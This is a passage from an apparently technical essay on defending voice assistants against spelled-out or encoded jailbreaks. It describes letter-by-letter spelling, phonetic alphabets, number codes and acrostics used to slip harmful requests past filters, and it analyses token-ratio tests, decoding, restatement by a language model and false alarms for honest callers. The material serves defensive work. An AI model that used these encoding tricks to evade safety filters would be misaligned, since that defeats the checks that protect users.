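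Punctuation can change the result for a short code. "Golf, alfa, romeo" has 17 characters. If each word and comma takes one token, the average is 3.4 characters per token and the phrase passes. If "alfa" and "romeo" each split into two tokens, the average falls to 2.4 and the test flags the phrase. That would be luck, since the extra tokens would come from how the tokeniser divides two names.

A filter can also miss a spelled-out word in a longer sentence. "How often should I water a g a r d e n?" has 39 characters and about 13 tokens, an average of 3.0 characters per token, which is just above all the thresholds. Zychlinski and Kainan solve this by moving a short window along the text and testing each part separately. A five-token window inside the spelled-out word averages 2.0, which is low enough for the filter to detect it.

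The window causes false alarms of its own. In the shopping list "eggs, milk, rice, nuts", the five tokens in ", milk, rice," contain 13 characters, an average of 2.6, so with the same thresholds the filter would flag an ordinary list of short words. Removing the commas before the test would prevent this and also let the phonetic alphabet through more reliably.

The thresholds are for English. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan first use a second, older tokeniser to recognise such scripts. They did not test disguised text in those scripts. Spoken Urdu that a recogniser writes in Latin letters might also cause problems, because an English-centred tokeniser could break its words into small pieces.

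### Turning the code back into words

The number of characters per token can show that a transcript contains something odd, but not what it means. The filter therefore needs a decoded copy of the transcript. It should also check the original, because decoding can damage text that was already clear.

The simplest repair is to join single letters. A program finds runs of three or more, joins them and looks for dictionary words in the result. It should also convert letter names that the recogniser wrote by sound, such as "gee" and "ay". For a number code, it can replace each number from 1 to 26 with a letter. This garbles most phone numbers, which is harmless if only the filter's copy is changed.

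Allowing for transcription errors makes the joining riskier. Six letters can form 26⁶, or about 309 million, strings. If a filter looks for 1,000 forbidden six-letter words, a random six-letter booking code will match one about once in 309,000 codes. To catch "garten" as a version of "garden", the filter must also match strings with any single wrong letter, which adds 150 strings for each word. A random code then matches about once in 2,000. A company that takes 100,000 such codes a day would go from a false alarm roughly every three days to about 49 a day. Real names would cause false alarms more often than random codes because they resemble words. The surname "Harden", for example, is one letter away from "garden".

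To detect spelling in a phonetic alphabet, the filter needs a list of code words and some tolerance for errors, so that "gulf" still counts as "golf". It should act only on several code words in a row, since an ordinary phrase like "a hotel with golf in November" contains three. This method fails if the speaker invents an alphabet. For example, the first letters of "garlic, apples, rice, dates, eggs, nuts" spell "garden", but the words could also be a shopping list. The filter can instead look for an instruction to take the first letters, which would appear in the transcript in plain words.

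A language model can handle a wider range of codes. The developer asks it to restate the caller's request in plain language, then runs the filter on the restatement. The model could join spelled-out letters into words, follow an instruction to read only first letters, and perhaps use the rest of the conversation to choose between "flour" and "flower". It needs to be about as good at decoding as the assistant it protects, or the assistant will decode some requests that reach the filter still in code. It could also leave out the harmful part of a request, or obey the request instead of restating it. The extra step takes time, which matters in a spoken conversation.

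Sending only the restatement to the assistant would ensure that the filter and the assistant work from the same text. This is reasonable for a general question but dangerous for a name or booking code, where a single mistaken correction makes the value wrong, so those values need to be sent separately and unchanged.

The filter can also check the model's answer. This approach cut the success of spelled-word attacks in JALMBench and caught 57% to 93% of HarmGen's attacks when applied to the models' text. But an answer may never mention its subject. "Water it twice a week" looks harmless whatever "it" is, so the filter should check the request and the answer together. A caller could also ask for an answer in code, and the filter would then have to apply the same repairs to the assistant's words.

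### The cost to people who spell names and codes

A filter that blocks every run of single letters would block many honest callers. Many of them would be spelling something because the voice agent asked them to. "S M I T H" averages 1.8 characters per token, the same as "g a r d e n".

Honest callers who spell words aloud probably far outnumber attackers who do. In an invented example, 3,000 of a company's 10,000 daily callers spell something, and 5 of those 3,000 are attempting a jailbreak. Blocking all spelled words stops the 5 attackers but also turns away 2,995 honest callers. If the filter instead sends flagged transcripts to a model that restates them, and the combined check wrongly blocks 1% of the honest callers and catches 80% of the attackers, it turns away about 30 honest callers and stops 4 attackers. The quick test for spelled words is therefore more useful for choosing which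 transcripts need a closer look than for blocking calls by itself.

The mistakes would affect some people more than others. People with uncommon surnames have to spell them more often, and people whose accents a recogniser handles badly may have to repeat the spelling. Liao and colleagues found only a small increase in wrongful refusals with Whisper, but they measured it on harmless questions in synthetic speech. A useful test would have people spell real names, addresses and booking codes, and count how often the filter interrupts them.

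An application can reduce the problem by using the context of the conversation. If the agent has just asked for a surname, the application can store the caller's letters as a surname and keep them out of the instructions to the language model. A caller could still spell "garden" as a surname and then ask how often to water "the thing I just spelled". The filter would need to check that question together with the stored letters, even though accepting them at first was reasonable.
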